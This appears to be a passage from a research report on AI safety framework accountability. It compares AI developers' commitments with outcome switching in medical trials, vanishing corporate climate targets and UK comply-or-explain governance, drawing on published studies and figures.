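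Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers reported the outcomes they had registered. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and compared each report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and to declare and explain any changes. The team counted declared changes as correct reporting, so it looked only for undeclared ones.

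Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes. Authors correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had planned and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial, and declared only about 14% of all the outcomes they added.

The 87% figure includes many small discrepancies. Trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 27 of 28 main outcomes, yet 20 of the 22 trials still needed a correction. A review of 27 earlier studies gives a better idea of how common serious switching is. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome.

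Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The other two journals published all the letters they received, at least online.

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare a report with its protocol, although this took the team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at two journals said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, but they published reports that included unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that planning outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". The guidelines allow authors to change outcomes if they declare the changes, so nobody had demanded strict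 adherence to the original plan.

In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed 20 research teams' replies to the published letters. Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers thought they could change outcomes until they saw the data, but the guidelines require them to declare any change made after the trial starts. Others cited protocols that the public could not read and that differed from the registry. OpenAI's defence of its GPT-5.3-Codex release likewise relied on an intended meaning that readers could not have checked beforehand.

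The COMPare team could have made mistakes in judging other people's work. It published its scoring sheets for every trial so that authors and editors could challenge them, and learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies. Readers can trust its results more than a count whose individual judgements they cannot inspect.

### Climate targets due in 2020

Corporate climate targets resemble AI commitments more closely, because companies usually set their own. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020, using the companies' yearly reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy.

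By their own accounts, 633 companies (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) kept reporting to CDP but stopped mentioning the target before giving an outcome. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, which did not mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements. By then it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

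The success rate is 88% if these 320 companies are left out and 61% if they are all counted as failures. Jiang and colleagues could use emissions data to calculate the outcome for those that had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, and found that 63% of them would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320, the overall success rate would be about 72%. Wang and colleagues had no comparable data on AI companies, so they could not make this correction when a company was silent.

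Some companies replaced the target they dropped with a more ambitious one, so not every disappearance was an attempt to hide a failure. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of them.

Jiang and colleagues found that companies faced almost no penalty for missing their targets. The media covered missed targets at only three of the 88 companies that reported missing them, and all three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. On average, missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage. Yet companies had gained better ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced the targets. Research on audience costs assumes that an audience notices a broken promise, but hardly any audience noticed these.

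Two of the three companies in the news may have lost market value because they admitted missing their targets. Over about two weeks around the articles, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz did roughly 4% and 6% worse than expected. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. But if admitting failure attracts coverage and silence does not, companies have a reason to drop a target without announcing it.

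Companies were less likely to meet their targets in countries that required them to disclose environmental information. In those countries, 57% met their targets and 34% let them disappear, compared with 71% and 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Companies in countries without such laws may also exaggerate their success more often. The comparison doesn't show that the laws caused the difference, but it is a reason to check whether AI companies remove precise commitments from their frameworks as enforcement becomes more likely.

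As with AI commitments, some companies may promise only the emissions cuts they already expect to make. To account for this, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, compared companies that promised to reach net zero emissions by around mid-century with similar companies that had not. If emissions fell by 10% in the first group and 8% in the second, for example, this method would attribute only two percentage points of the fall to the promise.

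Dietz and Hastreiter found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts after companies adopted the targets. Their estimates mostly pointed towards lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies did improve some of their more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before they announced the target. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the promises are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 work at Anthropic describes a stronger effect, but it is one insider's judgement about one company, with no comparison group.

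### British companies that comply or explain

Companies listed in London can depart from the UK's corporate governance code if they say so and explain why. Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They examined eight provisions, such as requiring most non-executive directors to be independent and limiting executives' notice periods to a year.

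Companies could legally refuse to follow the code's recommendations, but average compliance with a provision rose from 77% to 91%. The largest increase was for executives' contracts, from 35% to 80%. The study has no comparison group, so other pressures, including the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, may explain some of the rise.

Companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures from the code, although it required one, and most of the reasons they did give were generic. The news agency Reuters, for example, said it had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present". Only about two departures in ten came with a reason specific to the company's circumstances. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues counted a reason as good if it was specific and verifiable, without judging whether it made business sense.

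Companies rarely improved a poor explanation and tended to repeat it every year until they complied. The code left enforcement to shareholders, who seemed to care whether a company complied but not how well it explained a departure. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions and explained itself badly or not at all. Shareholders put little pressure on it until its profits suffered after a takeover in 2004. It then appointed its first five non-executive directors within about six months.

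Investors may have been missing useful information. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about five percentage points a year more than shares in companies that gave poor reasons or none. The difference was larger after adjusting for company size and valuation, though the researchers did not rule out every other explanation. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), a journal version of the study, also reports that companies often used standard explanations and that there were problems with monitoring and enforcement.

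Explanations may have improved since. The regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed 100 companies and found that their explanations were increasingly clear and specific (FRC, 2025). The regulator is not a neutral judge, because it is responsible for the code and describes its flexibility as a strength. Departures from the code remain common. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton found in a recent review that 31% of large listed companies did not comply in full, down from 35% in 2024.

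The British record suggests that many of the explanations SB 53 requires when developers change their AI frameworks will also be generic, unless someone with influence over the company reads them and objects.

### How far the comparison goes

| Field | Fixed earlier record | Measurable outcome | Outside checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Dated registry entries and some protocols | Yes | Journal editors, and briefly COMPare | At most a published correction in most cases |
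| Climate targets | Yearly reports to CDP | Yes, but companies report it themselves | Almost none | None detected on average |
| British governance code | A shared code that outsiders wrote | Yes, for most provisions | Shareholders | Shareholder pressure, often after poor results |
| AI safety frameworks | The company's own text, often with old versions | Only for some commitments | Watchdogs and a few evaluators | Legal penalties available, none yet in California |

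Several AI companies publish old versions of their frameworks or a list of changes, so researchers could run something like COMPare for AI. They could take every frontier model released in a year, list what the company's framework required when training began, and check each item against the system card. They would need to count declared changes separately and report items they couldn't verify as unverified, not as failures.

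Such a count would still be harder to interpret than those in other fields. A climate target for 2020 came due in 2020, whatever the company thought of its progress. But an AI developer can prevent a commitment from coming due by not determining whether a model has reached the relevant threshold, or by removing the commitment first. Anthropic's promise to pause would count as neither kept nor broken, like the climate targets that disappeared, although Anthropic removed it openly.

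AI companies also have better reasons than medical researchers to revise their commitments. Medical researchers plan outcomes for a trial they are about to run, whereas developers write rules for abilities that no model yet has, so it would be unfair to treat every revision as a breach. But COMPare's rule, which accepts any change that authors declare, would be too lenient for AI. Readers of a medical report can discount an outcome if they know it was changed, but disclosing a weakened safeguard doesn't protect the people exposed to a dangerous model.

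Dietz and Hastreiter's method would also be hard to apply to AI developers. They had nearly 2,000 companies to compare, more than a third of which had made no net zero promise by 2024. Most leading AI developers have a framework. Those without one, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, differ from the American companies in the laws they face, their resources and their markets. With so few companies, researchers could not separate the effect of a framework from these differences.

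An average also doesn't show how much each commitment matters. A developer might publish every report on time and still fail to protect the weights of its most dangerous model. Outsiders can easily count the reports, but to check the security they would need confidential access, which the developer controls.
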